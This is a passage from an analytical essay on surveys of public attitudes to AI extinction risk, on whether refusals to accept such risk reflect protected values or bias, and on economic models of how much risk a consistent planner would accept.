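Answers also depend on whether the question mentions AI. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. It estimated that about 9% of British adults would mention AI, 58% climate change, and 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Someone who doesn't think of AI when asked about extinction may still call it a moderate risk when a pollster brings it up.

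Many questionnaires can't record small probabilities. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of 1%, so a person who believed the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to answer either 0% or 1%. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". That range includes both 1 in a billion, which means eight expected deaths among eight billion people, and 4.9%, which means 392 million. This loss of detail may be tolerable when the question is how likely extinction is, but a question about how much risk people would accept would miss most of the disagreement if it used the same ranges.

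Kestin and Soares also show how quickly some people's estimates can change. They surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range about an hour later. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to come and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, so we can't infer much about the general public from the size of the change. But most of the public probably resembles the newcomers more than the experts.

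Shortly before the Politico poll, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. This news may have raised the poll's figures. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in September, compared with 55% in March, in an earlier release also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either the news had little effect on people's general opinion of AI, or it changed their view of extinction without changing their view of daily life. Quinnipiac's figures can't settle this because the March release doesn't include a question about extinction.

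Some of these surveys come from organisations with a position on the issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI to people before asking about them. Soares heads an institute that warns about extinction from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues, who think policymakers pay too much attention to speculative risks, point out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey of researchers focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises how that survey framed its question. A sponsor's views are a reason to read the exact question, though they don't make a result false.

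Even polls with identical wording can produce different results. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with it that June. A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found 70% agreement among voters in July, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The samples differed, and the answer options may have too, so it is unclear how much of the variation reflects real disagreement.

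Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) describes an exception, a Russian online poll of 1,800 adults from 3 to 6 November 2026. Fifty-nine percent considered fears that AI could escape human control justified, and 31% considered them exaggerated. Older Russians were more likely to call the fears justified (68% of those over 60, against 49% of those under 30). In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Concern may therefore vary with age differently in the two countries, though the poll questions were not the same.

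### Do people want what AI offers?

Many Americans don't expect much benefit from AI to weigh against its risks. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, but only 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive, and 13% that it would create many new jobs. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports these results and also that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Earlier that year, an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found that 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

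A person who expects AI to do more harm than good has no reason to accept a risk of extinction for it, so they can refuse without holding a protected value. The same person might accept some risk of extinction for a technology they wanted.

Some people do see large benefits and still hesitate. In its full report, the Future of Life Institute (2025) says that majorities rated AI's benefits as good reasons to develop it and its risks as good reasons not to. But since people rated the reasons separately, they didn't have to decide which mattered more. The AP-NORC poll has the same problem. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. This suggests that control matters to more people than innovation does, but it doesn't show how much innovation any of them would give up for control.

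Distrust is another possible reason for refusal. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### A survey that could tell a refusal from a low limit

A better survey would first ask people how much they would want an AI system's benefits if it carried no risk. The system could be one that would cure most diseases, for example. Researchers would exclude anyone who didn't want it from this part of the analysis, since their refusal of a risky version wouldn't show how they felt about the risk of extinction. Interviewers would then say that independent scientists had agreed on the chance of extinction, and ask whether people could suppose this was true.

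The odds would come next: 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. Few people have a feel for such numbers, but the last three are roughly the chances of tossing ten, twenty and thirty heads in a row. At each level, people could accept, refuse or say they didn't know. They could also choose "I would not accept this at any probability, however small".

People who refuse even a 1 in a billion risk may just think the benefit is too small. Interviewers could keep the risk the same and add more benefits, such as an end to poverty, before asking whether any benefit could be enough. They could also describe an AI system that carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction but removes a 2 in 1,000 risk from pandemics. Someone who wants humanity to survive above all else should accept this system because it halves the danger, while someone who thinks it is always wrong to put humanity at risk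 should refuse it.

| Pattern of answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Refuses at 1 in 1,000, accepts at 1 in a million | A low limit |
| Refuses at all four levels, accepts when the benefit grows | The first benefit was too small |
| Refuses throughout, and doesn't believe the stated odds | Distrust, possibly with a protected value as well |
| Refuses for any benefit, accepts when AI lowers the total risk | A protected value for human survival |
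| Refuses for any benefit, even when AI lowers the total risk | A rule against causing the risk, or an objection to AI itself |

The last row may combine people who object to the extinction risk with people who think creating advanced AI is wrong whatever its benefits. The second group would refuse even if extinction were impossible, and other surveys have asked about their view directly.

Researchers would also need to test the order and format of the questions, because Baron and Leshner's respondents were stricter when they stated their values first, and a list of odds may encourage people to accept some risk. They could randomly divide people into four groups. Half the people would see the whole list and half would see a single probability, and within each half, some would state their values first and others last. A margin of error of about three percentage points for each group would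 require 1,000 people per group, or around 4,000 in each country.

Some people who accept a risk of 1 in a million will have treated it as zero. Interviewers could identify them by asking whether they would also accept a thousand different technologies that each carried this risk. Together these would carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. A person who accepts all thousand but refuses a single technology with a 1 in 1,000 risk probably rounded the smaller risk down to zero, so their first answer should not count as a considered limit.

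## Is the refusal about human survival or about AI itself?

Someone might refuse an AI system that would cure most diseases but carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of human extinction, either because they treat human survival as a protected value or because they think creating AI is wrong whatever its effects. Offering the same cures with no extinction risk would distinguish these reasons. People who refused to protect human survival would no longer have a reason to refuse, while people who object to creating AI would still refuse. Another test is to keep the extinction risk but have it come from something other than AI.

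| Offer | Someone who protects human survival | Someone who objects to AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cures from AI, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cures from AI, with no risk of extinction | Accepts | Refuses |
| Cures from another technology, with a 1 in 1,000 risk | Refuses | May accept |

A person can hold both views. A bigger problem is that respondents may not believe the offer is riskless. Someone who treats human survival as a protected value and suspects that the real risk is 1 in 100 will refuse, and researchers will wrongly count them as objecting to AI itself. Researchers can avoid this by asking about uses of AI that could hardly kill anyone, such as making pictures. Psychologists have done this using a method from research on genetically modified food.

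### "No matter how great the benefits"

Consequence insensitivity means saying that one's opposition would stay the same whatever the benefits and however small the harms. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, measured it in an online survey of American adults in 2013. They adapted four statements from Baron and Spranca and asked people whether they agreed with each of them about genetically engineering plants and animals. Two tested for quantity insensitivity and for the belief that the rule binds everyone. The other two, which the researchers used to classify people, ran roughly as follows:

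- I do not oppose this.
- This should be prohibited, however great the benefits and however minor the risks.

Anyone who disagreed with the first statement and agreed with the second counted as an absolute opponent. Of the 859 people who passed the attention checks, 56 agreed with both statements, and the researchers set these contradictory answers aside. Among the remaining 803, 64% opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of those were absolute opponents. Absolute opponents made up 46% of the sample, while 19% opposed the technology but would allow exceptions.

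When Scott and colleagues asked the same people about fishing methods that kill dolphins, absolute opposition was even more common, with 72% saying they would prohibit such methods whatever the benefits. Far fewer of the students in Baron and Leshner's interviews had ruled out eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins. People probably find it easier to demand a ban on what fishermen do than to stop eating the tuna themselves.

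The researchers also tried to change people's minds in a pilot study with 355 online workers. Some read and rated ten arguments for genetically modified food before answering the four statements, and the others did so afterwards. Two of the arguments described large benefits for the world's poor, such as preventing blindness. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who read the arguments first and 35% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if the groups were about equal in size, these figures are also consistent with a true fall of 15 points, so the pilot can't show that the arguments failed.

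Absolute opposition to genetically engineered food is common in France and Germany as well as the United States. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in the three countries and found that 93.1% of French opponents and 87.4% of German opponents were consequence insensitive. According to the slides of their 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, absolute opponents made up 85% of everyone surveyed in France, 73% in Germany and 53% in the United States. In each country, 12% or fewer opposed the technology but allowed exceptions.

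These findings all rest on what people say, and Scott and her co-authors warn that people may be less committed than they claim. Many absolute opponents of genetically modified food probably eat it, perhaps without knowing, because many packaged foods in the United States contain genetically modified maize or soya.

Agreement with the statement about prohibition would be ambiguous in a survey about advanced AI, because a minor risk is not the same as no risk. Someone who would accept advanced AI only if it carried no extinction risk could agree that it should be prohibited "however minor the risks", and so could someone who would reject it even with no such risk. The statement separates these two people only when the technology could not cause extinction.

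### Opposing AI that threatens nobody's survival

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht, Yoel Inbar and other psychologists, applies this approach to AI. The researchers first analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language in those about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. According to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, the study covered 69,890 headlines, and AI ranked slightly or clearly above both other technologies. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to the same summary. Headlines are an imperfect guide to public opinion, because an editor may use moral language to report somebody else's complaint.

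The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, 6% to 44% of participants opposed it outright. Most opponents said that the benefits and risks would make no difference, that the amount of use didn't matter, and that the use would be wrong everywhere.

Most opponents can still be a small part of the public. About 44% of the sample opposed the least popular use, so if most of them were consequence insensitive, that group made up between 22% and 44% of the sample. For the most widely accepted use, which about 6% opposed, the range is 3% to 6%. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three of the four uses it covered: art, companionship and legal AI.

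None of these uses carries any obvious risk of human extinction, so a person who would ban AI-generated art whatever its benefits is unlikely to be protecting human survival, at least directly. But someone who thinks AI companies are endangering humanity might refuse to support any of their products, just as people who protect forests refuse to buy shares in companies that destroy them. The researchers could check for this by asking opponents of AI art whether they also fear extinction.

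The last study tested behaviour by giving earlier participants a task in which using AI would help them, 75 days after the survey for some and 573 days after for others. People whose survey answers had been one standard deviation more moralized used AI 42% less. The long delay makes it unlikely that those answers reflected just a passing mood.

This result supports the claim that moralized answers are related to behavior, but it doesn't show that anyone's refusal was absolute. An absolute refuser would not use AI at all, and an average reduction of 42% could come from a few people abstaining, many cutting back, or both. People who moralize AI may also trust it less or have less practice with it, and either could reduce their use without any moral motive.

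### How many people think creating AI is wrong?

Questions about art or legal tools don't measure what people think of AI as a whole. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey in October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults whether they agreed with more general statements (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table groups all levels of agreement together, and all levels of disagreement together.

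| Statement | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 49.5% | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 46.2% | 24.9% | 28.9% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 33.8% | 30.6% | 35.6% |
| Creating AI is a matter of right and wrong | 39.0% | 36.8% | 24.2% |

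Almost half of respondents rejected the idea that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and about a quarter accepted it. Only 7.1% strongly agreed, and half of those who agreed did so "somewhat", which fits poorly with an absolute principle. More people agreed with this statement than agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, so some must have called it wrong without seeing it as a moral question.

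The first statement mentions benefits but not risks. Someone who doesn't object to AI itself, but wouldn't risk human extinction for any benefit and believes AI could cause it, could also agree with the statement. The 26.5% may therefore include such people, and is probably closer to a maximum for the share who object to AI itself than to an estimate of it, although some of those who answered "neither" may lean towards that view. The Politico poll of September 2026 found 48% in favour of a pause. The two surveys were a year apart and used different samples, but they suggest that a good deal of the support for restraint comes from people who don't object to AI itself.

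In the Wisconsin survey, 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, more than twice the share who thought creating AI was wrong regardless of the benefits. Many people apparently expect AI to cross such boundaries but still don't reject it altogether.

### What "nothing would change my mind" could mean

The moralization paper argues that opposition to AI often starts as a moral intuition and that people find their reasons later. Its evidence is that opponents who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons, even though they had said that practical effects would not change their view. According to the summary reprinted on Marginal Revolution, anyone who gives three different reasons for opposing AI, each of which soon collapses, is probably feeling rather than thinking.

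The researchers also found that people who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others, and a model with a single underlying factor explained this pattern best. They infer that people have a general moral attitude to AI rather than judging the risks and benefits of each use separately.

A single factor doesn't show where the attitude came from. Someone who believes that AI companies took other people's work without permission has the same reason to oppose AI art, chatbots and legal tools, and may have thought about it carefully. The factor also mostly describes differences between people rather than between uses of AI. In the school example, a general factor can explain why some pupils do better at everything even if the physics exam is much harder than the others.

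In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 12 each from a list of 100 ways of using or treating AI. Ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, depending on the use. The researchers could predict a use's average rating very accurately from how many people called it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or bad for accountability. Risk and benefit are ordinary practical concerns, so the public as a whole does not seem to judge AI by a blanket rule. But "unnatural" and "dishonest" may be moral objections that no benefit would outweigh, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone's opposition was absolute.

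Some opponents may be following a principle they have thought through. For example, someone may believe that anyone accused of a crime has a right to be judged by a human. Evidence that an AI judge makes fewer mistakes does not answer that objection. Similarly, someone who thinks a romantic companion has to be able to care about them might not be swayed by the fact that people with AI companions report being less lonely. These people have reasons that don't concern consequences, so a question about benefits and risks can't distinguish them from people who have only a feeling.

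Other opponents may not believe the hypothetical. Gray and Schein make this objection to the study of genetically modified food in *No Absolutism Here* (2016). They ask readers whether child prostitution should be prohibited however great its benefits. Almost everyone will say yes and be unable to imagine any benefits. Their answer is based entirely on harm to children, even though it looks insensitive to harm. Gray and Schein could not find a pamphlet, book or website that condemned genetically modified food while conceding that it did some good.

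Gray and Schein also reanalysed the data from Scott's survey. The risk people saw in the food predicted their support for regulating it somewhat more strongly among absolute opponents (a coefficient of 0.56) than among other opponents of the technology (0.41). If absolute opponents ignored consequences, perceived risk should have had little to do with how strictly they wanted to regulate the food. Gray and Schein conclude that the absolutism is "empty", meaning that people are wrong about what drives their own judgments.

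The original researchers replied that people can refuse every trade without thinking the practice is harmless, since people usually protect things because they think losing them would be terrible. They also suggested that strong moral conviction may lead people to see more risk, which would produce the same correlation. Both points seem right, but they don't remove the doubt about the hypothetical, because an opponent who is certain that the food causes cancer has not really said what they would think if it didn't.

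Someone who says that no benefit would change their mind could still be persuaded by an argument. In the 2019 talk, Inbar and colleagues report that opposition to genetically engineered food responds specifically to arguments that counter the moral objection. For example, someone who considers the technology unnatural may be unmoved by figures on crop yields, but might reconsider on learning that genes sometimes move between species without human help. If people do respond this way, consequence insensitivity doesn't mean that they are closed to reason.

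An experiment could help separate the three explanations. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan to ask about 1,500 Americans whether they would replace human decisions with AI, in courts for some respondents and in weapons systems for others. The offered improvement starts at 1% and rises to 100% for those who keep refusing. Anyone who refuses every improvement on every measure counts as a "never-switcher". Half the respondents consider an AI that acts alone, and half consider one that a human can overrule. Someone who believes humans must make the final decision should accept the second kind, while someone who feels AI has no place in a courtroom would probably reject both.

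The plan also includes a test with real money. Respondents can cancel, reduce, keep or increase a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against such uses of AI or on related civil rights. Those who keep the donation at $100 earn a 75-cent bonus, while those who double it earn no bonus. Giving up 75 cents is a small sacrifice, but it is more than a questionnaire usually involves. The researchers carry out the choice of one randomly selected respondent.

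### Can people be right to moralize AI?

Inzlicht and Oldemburgo de Mello disagree about what should follow from their moralization paper. Inzlicht, who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, calls AI "normal technology" in his introduction to *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), and complains that people hold strong opinions about it that they sometimes refuse to examine. He thinks people should moralize as little as possible, and that any moral judgments they do make should respond to evidence about consequences. He accepts that some absolute rules are needed but warns that they can easily lead people astray. His example is that majorities in many countries condemn homosexuality and no evidence can persuade them otherwise.

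Oldemburgo de Mello wants critics to take part in research and regulation, not to stop moralizing AI. She argues that companies, which have far more money and influence, can easily dismiss objections that get the facts wrong. In a later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), she grants that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it actually is, given what researchers know about AI and about how people come to moralize things.

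Inzlicht's complaint applies most directly to people who object to AI itself, because no fact about its effects would change their answer. It applies less well to people who refuse only to gamble with human survival. They also ignore the size of the benefits, but their refusal depends on the factual claim that AI could cause extinction, and they should stop refusing if that claim turned out to be false. In practice they might never have reason to, because no evidence could show that the risk was exactly zero.

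## Do the refusals reflect a bias?

Inzlicht wants moral judgments to respond to evidence about consequences. Some psychologists and legal scholars go further and argue that refusing a tradeoff absolutely is a mistake. For human survival, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person who says "no at any odds" ignores how likely extinction is and how much good the gamble would do.
2. Odds and amounts matter morally.
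3. People often give up such refusals when they reflect on them.
4. So the refusal is an error, or a sensible rule that someone has stretched too far.

Baron's version starts from utilitarianism, which judges a decision by how much it benefits everyone affected. He doesn't think intuitions can test that standard, because its purpose is to correct them. Since many people reject utilitarianism, he also offers a conditional argument. If you care about consequences, habits of thought that make you disregard them will tend to give you worse ones. Lim and Baron apply this to government agencies, which must divide money among many goods. A government that spent its whole budget on saving species would neglect the values that other citizens protect.

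The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares moral rules to the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that people use to estimate probabilities. He argues in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005) that moral shortcuts are widespread, that they produce moral errors, and that we can recognise the errors without taking a contentious moral view. For example, "do not knowingly cause a death" is a good rule for daily life, but a government that builds a highway knows that some people will die on it, and hardly anyone thinks governments should build no highways.

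Sunstein's most convincing example is an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two cars. In the first, the driver had a 2% chance of dying in a serious accident. The second had a better airbag, which cut that chance to 1% but added a 1 in 10,000 chance that the airbag would kill the driver. More than two thirds of people chose the first car, nearly doubling their risk of death. They apparently saw a safety device that kills as a kind of betrayal, and he thinks they were applying a rule about disloyal people to a piece of equipment.

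"Never gamble with everybody's life" could be a rule of the same sort. It is right in almost any situation a person is likely to face, but it might be wrong when the risk is 1 in a billion and the benefit is enormous.

### Refusing despite the odds

Someone who refuses a risk at any odds may still take the odds into account. A person can turn down both a 1 in 10 risk and a 1 in a million risk while thinking the first is far worse and campaigning much harder against it. Baron and Leshner's respondents with protected values did react to probabilities and amounts. Only the decision to refuse is unaffected by the odds, and rules normally work this way. For example, a judge may know exactly how useful a confession obtained by torture would be and still exclude it.

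The fact that odds and amounts matter morally doesn't mean they can outweigh everything else. Someone can believe that cures matter a great deal and that nobody may risk the lives of everyone on Earth to get them. Sunstein tries to avoid this dispute by assuming only that consequences count for something. That is enough in the airbag case, because the drivers want to stay alive but choose the car more likely to kill them. But a person who refuses to gamble with human survival isn't defeating their own purpose. Showing that they are wrong requires showing that the benefits outweigh the objection, which is a contentious moral view.

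In a reply to Sunstein, Mikhail (2005) objects that he offers a theory of moral errors without a theory of correct moral judgment. A related reply, *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), distinguishes shortcuts from rules about right and wrong, arguing that people maintain the rules deliberately, even if the rules began as automatic emotional reactions. For example, a driver who sees the airbag figures side by side may be embarrassed by their choice, but a pacifist has usually already heard the argument that a war would save lives.

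Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, takes the other side. Critics often object that utilitarianism conflicts with common moral intuitions, and he thinks the objection loses its force once we understand how much those intuitions depend on heuristics. His argument seems right for intuitions that people can't defend, but it doesn't tell us which ones those are.

Sunstein also distrusts reactions to exotic cases, because a shortcut that works in familiar situations may fail in strange ones. Human extinction is an extreme example, but any doubt this casts on the feeling that the gamble is wrong applies equally to the feeling that cures for most diseases must be worth a 1 in 1,000 risk.

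### When people compare two decisions

The evidence is mixed on whether refusals give way on reflection. When Baron and Leshner challenged people to think of exceptions, people kept most of their protected answers. Refusals gave way more easily in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008), which showed people officials' decisions in pairs instead of one at a time. When people saw both decisions, their approval depended on the total harm but not on whether the official did the harm or allowed it.

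This is better evidence than it may seem, because the page with both decisions made it as easy to see who had caused harm as to see how much harm there was. People still gave no weight to who had caused it.

In another of his studies, participants considered 14 dilemmas in which harming one person would save six. One variant described the harmful act more vividly, to provoke outrage, and another raised the number at risk from six to 20. Judgments depended partly on whether a dilemma drew attention to the rule or to the consequences. Both descriptions can be accurate, so the finding shows that people's answers are unstable but doesn't show which answer they should settle on.

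The comparison of two decisions, like most of the exceptions that Baron and Leshner's respondents thought of, set a smaller harm against a greater harm to the same thing. It therefore gives no reason to think that people would accept an added extinction risk in return for wealth.

Bartels quotes the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who believed in absolute prohibitions but thought it would be fanatical to uphold the one against killing an innocent person if breaking it would save a whole nation. For a catastrophe on that scale, he was willing to suspend the usual categories of right and wrong. This exception supports breaking a rule to prevent extinction, but not risking extinction for a benefit, because taking that risk could cause the catastrophe.

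### The costs of moralizing

Even if a refusal isn't an error, it may do harm. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz, Inbar et al., 2018), a review, argues that moral conviction often prevents societies from adopting useful technology and makes compromise between groups harder. In an American survey it cites, 88% of scientists thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Telling people about the benefits and the weak evidence of danger didn't improve attitudes in the studies it describes, and in one study attitudes got worse. The review also discusses measles in Ontario, where about 90% of seven-year-olds had received the vaccine, below the 95% doctors recommended to protect the whole population.

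The review's most relevant finding is that moral views affect what people believe about safety. In a study by Schwartz and Inbar, people who thought some matters should be left to God disapproved of technologies such as human cloning and doubted their safety. If the same thing happens with AI, someone who finds the gamble repugnant may come to believe that the risk is larger than the evidence supports, and then cite that risk as their reason for refusing.

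The vaccine example is weaker than the one about food. The evidence that opposition to vaccination has a moral cause is that it is more common among people who are easily disgusted, but disgust at blood or dirt is not obviously a moral conviction. Kovacheff and colleagues acknowledge that people also reject genetically modified food because they distrust science or dislike large agricultural companies.

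The argument also depends on the technology being safe. Moral opposition to a vaccine causes deaths if the vaccine is safe and prevents them if it is dangerous. Scientists largely agree that the food and the vaccines are safe, but the median researcher in the large 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI at 5%. We can't call the refusal of AI harmful until we know whether the danger is real.

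### Infinite weight and absolute rules

A separate objection is that refusers can't live by what they say. Someone who gave human survival infinite value would have to spend everything they could on it, and almost nobody does. On that valuation, any programme that lowered the chance of extinction, even by 1 in a trillion, would be worth more than all the world's schools and hospitals, because a trillionth of infinity is still infinite.

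Assigning survival infinite value also misrepresents what refusers care about. It makes a 1 in 10 chance of extinction exactly as bad as a 1 in a billion chance, because both expected losses are infinite. Ranking options by the chance of survival, and considering other goods only to break ties, would correctly favor the smaller risk. But exact ties almost never occur, so the person would still have to devote everything to survival.

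In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley find a similar problem in a prominent argument for reducing the risk of catastrophe for the sake of future generations. The argument implies that humanity should reduce the risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so they think a democratic government can't use it to guide policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on reducing the risk than governments do now.

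A person can think that societies neglect human survival without valuing it infinitely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. An earlier version of the paper points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

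The spending objection refutes infinite weight, but it doesn't refute a rule such as "do not create a risk of human extinction in order to gain something", which anyone can obey by not building the technology. But the rule must specify which acts it covers. Nobody can prove that opening a virus laboratory has no chance of contributing to extinction. The same is true of opening a school, since a pupil might grow up to design a terrible weapon. A rule against every act with any such chance would forbid nearly everything. Someone who holds the rule could exempt risks below a certain size, but would then be giving up "no at any odds". Or they could limit the rule to knowingly building something with a recognised way of killing everyone. The refusal would then remain absolute, though they would have to explain why a recognised risk of 1 in a billion is worse than an unrecognised risk that may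 be larger.

### What a consistent weigher would accept

The bias argument assumes that people should compare gains and losses. Even someone who did so consistently might refuse to trade off human survival more often than one would expect.

Let utility be a number that measures how good life is for the average person, with extinction at 0 and life today at 6. Measure consumption, meaning everything a person buys and uses, so that today's level is 1. Now suppose a technology would either raise consumption permanently or kill everyone, and that giving it up means staying as we are. The largest risk worth taking, *d*, satisfies

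(1 − *d*) × *u*(new) = *u*(now) = 6.

The 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). American estimates put the value of a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's consumption of $40,000.

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. One common assumption is *u* = 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption and ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, however rich people already are. A fiftyfold rise brings utility to 9.9, so *d* is 1 − 6/9.9, or about 39%. Another assumption is *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, under which utility can never exceed 7, so *d* can never exceed 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, even if everyone becomes infinitely rich.

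| Rise in consumption | Largest risk if *u* = 6 + ln *c* | Largest risk if *u* = 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Fiftyfold | 39% | 14% |
| Thousandfold | 54% | 14% |

These limits are far above what most people would call acceptable. On either assumption, a 1% risk of extinction would be worth taking for a permanent rise in consumption of a little over 6%, or around $2,500 a year. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the calculation. It applies a price that fits ordinary risks to individuals to the death of everyone, so it assumes that human survival can be traded for money, which refusers reject.

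It also gives very different results for rich and poor people. With the second formula, someone who lives on a quarter of average American consumption has a utility of 3, and the limit for unlimited wealth rises from 14% to 57%. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to take such gambles because extra consumption benefits them more.

### Jones's results

In the simpler of Jones's two models, a planner can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about 33%. This is lower than the 40% that the formula above gives for the same rise, because Jones's planner can stop at any time and does so when another year is no longer worth the risk. With the utility that levels off at 7, the planner stops after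 four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never turns the AI on with either utility formula. Jones says he made up these yearly risks for illustration.

The second model is closer to the question of how much risk to accept, since the planner must either take the whole risk at once or do without the AI. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept. The "curvature" of utility describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. A curvature of 1 makes utility logarithmic (Jones uses 1.01), and a curvature of 2 gives the formula that levels off at 7.

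| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, and half as many deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 7.1% in this model, half the 14% in the calculation above. Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, whereas it stays constant in the earlier calculation. People who gave up the technology would therefore still get rich, though slowly, and at Jones's discount rate this halves the limit.

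If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the limits rise steeply. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, but an extra year of life doesn't lose value in the same way. As Jones puts it, longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". Someone with no taboo against risking extinction might therefore refuse the risk for prosperity but accept the same risk for cures, because they value the cures more.

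In Jones's model, if utility is logarithmic and the potential gain is infinite consumption, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that economists usually assume a utility function with more curvature anyway. His response is reasonable, but it means he is choosing the formula partly by an intuition about extinction. Anyone who wants to dismiss the refusers' intuitions as bias has to explain why it is acceptable to rely on his.

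He also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all of these limits.

### If the alternative is to wait

In the choices discussed so far, refusing means losing the technology for good. In practice, people who refuse a dangerous AI system may get a safer one later. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, but he doesn't model this.

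A simple version is easy to add. Suppose that waiting *N* years would remove the risk entirely, and discount the future at 2% a year, the rate in Jones's main results. Taking the gamble now gains only those *N* years of better life, so the earlier limit shrinks to the share of the future's value that falls within them:

*d*(wait) = *d* × (1 − e^(−0.02*N*)).

| Length of the wait | Largest risk if *u* = 6 + ln *c* | Largest risk if *u* = 7 − 1/*c* |
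|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 years | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| 50 years | 25% | 8.9% |
| Forever | 39% | 14% |

These figures are for a fiftyfold rise in consumption. Even the person with logarithmic utility, who would accept a 39% risk to avoid losing that wealth forever, would turn down a 1% risk if they could have the wealth safely a year later.

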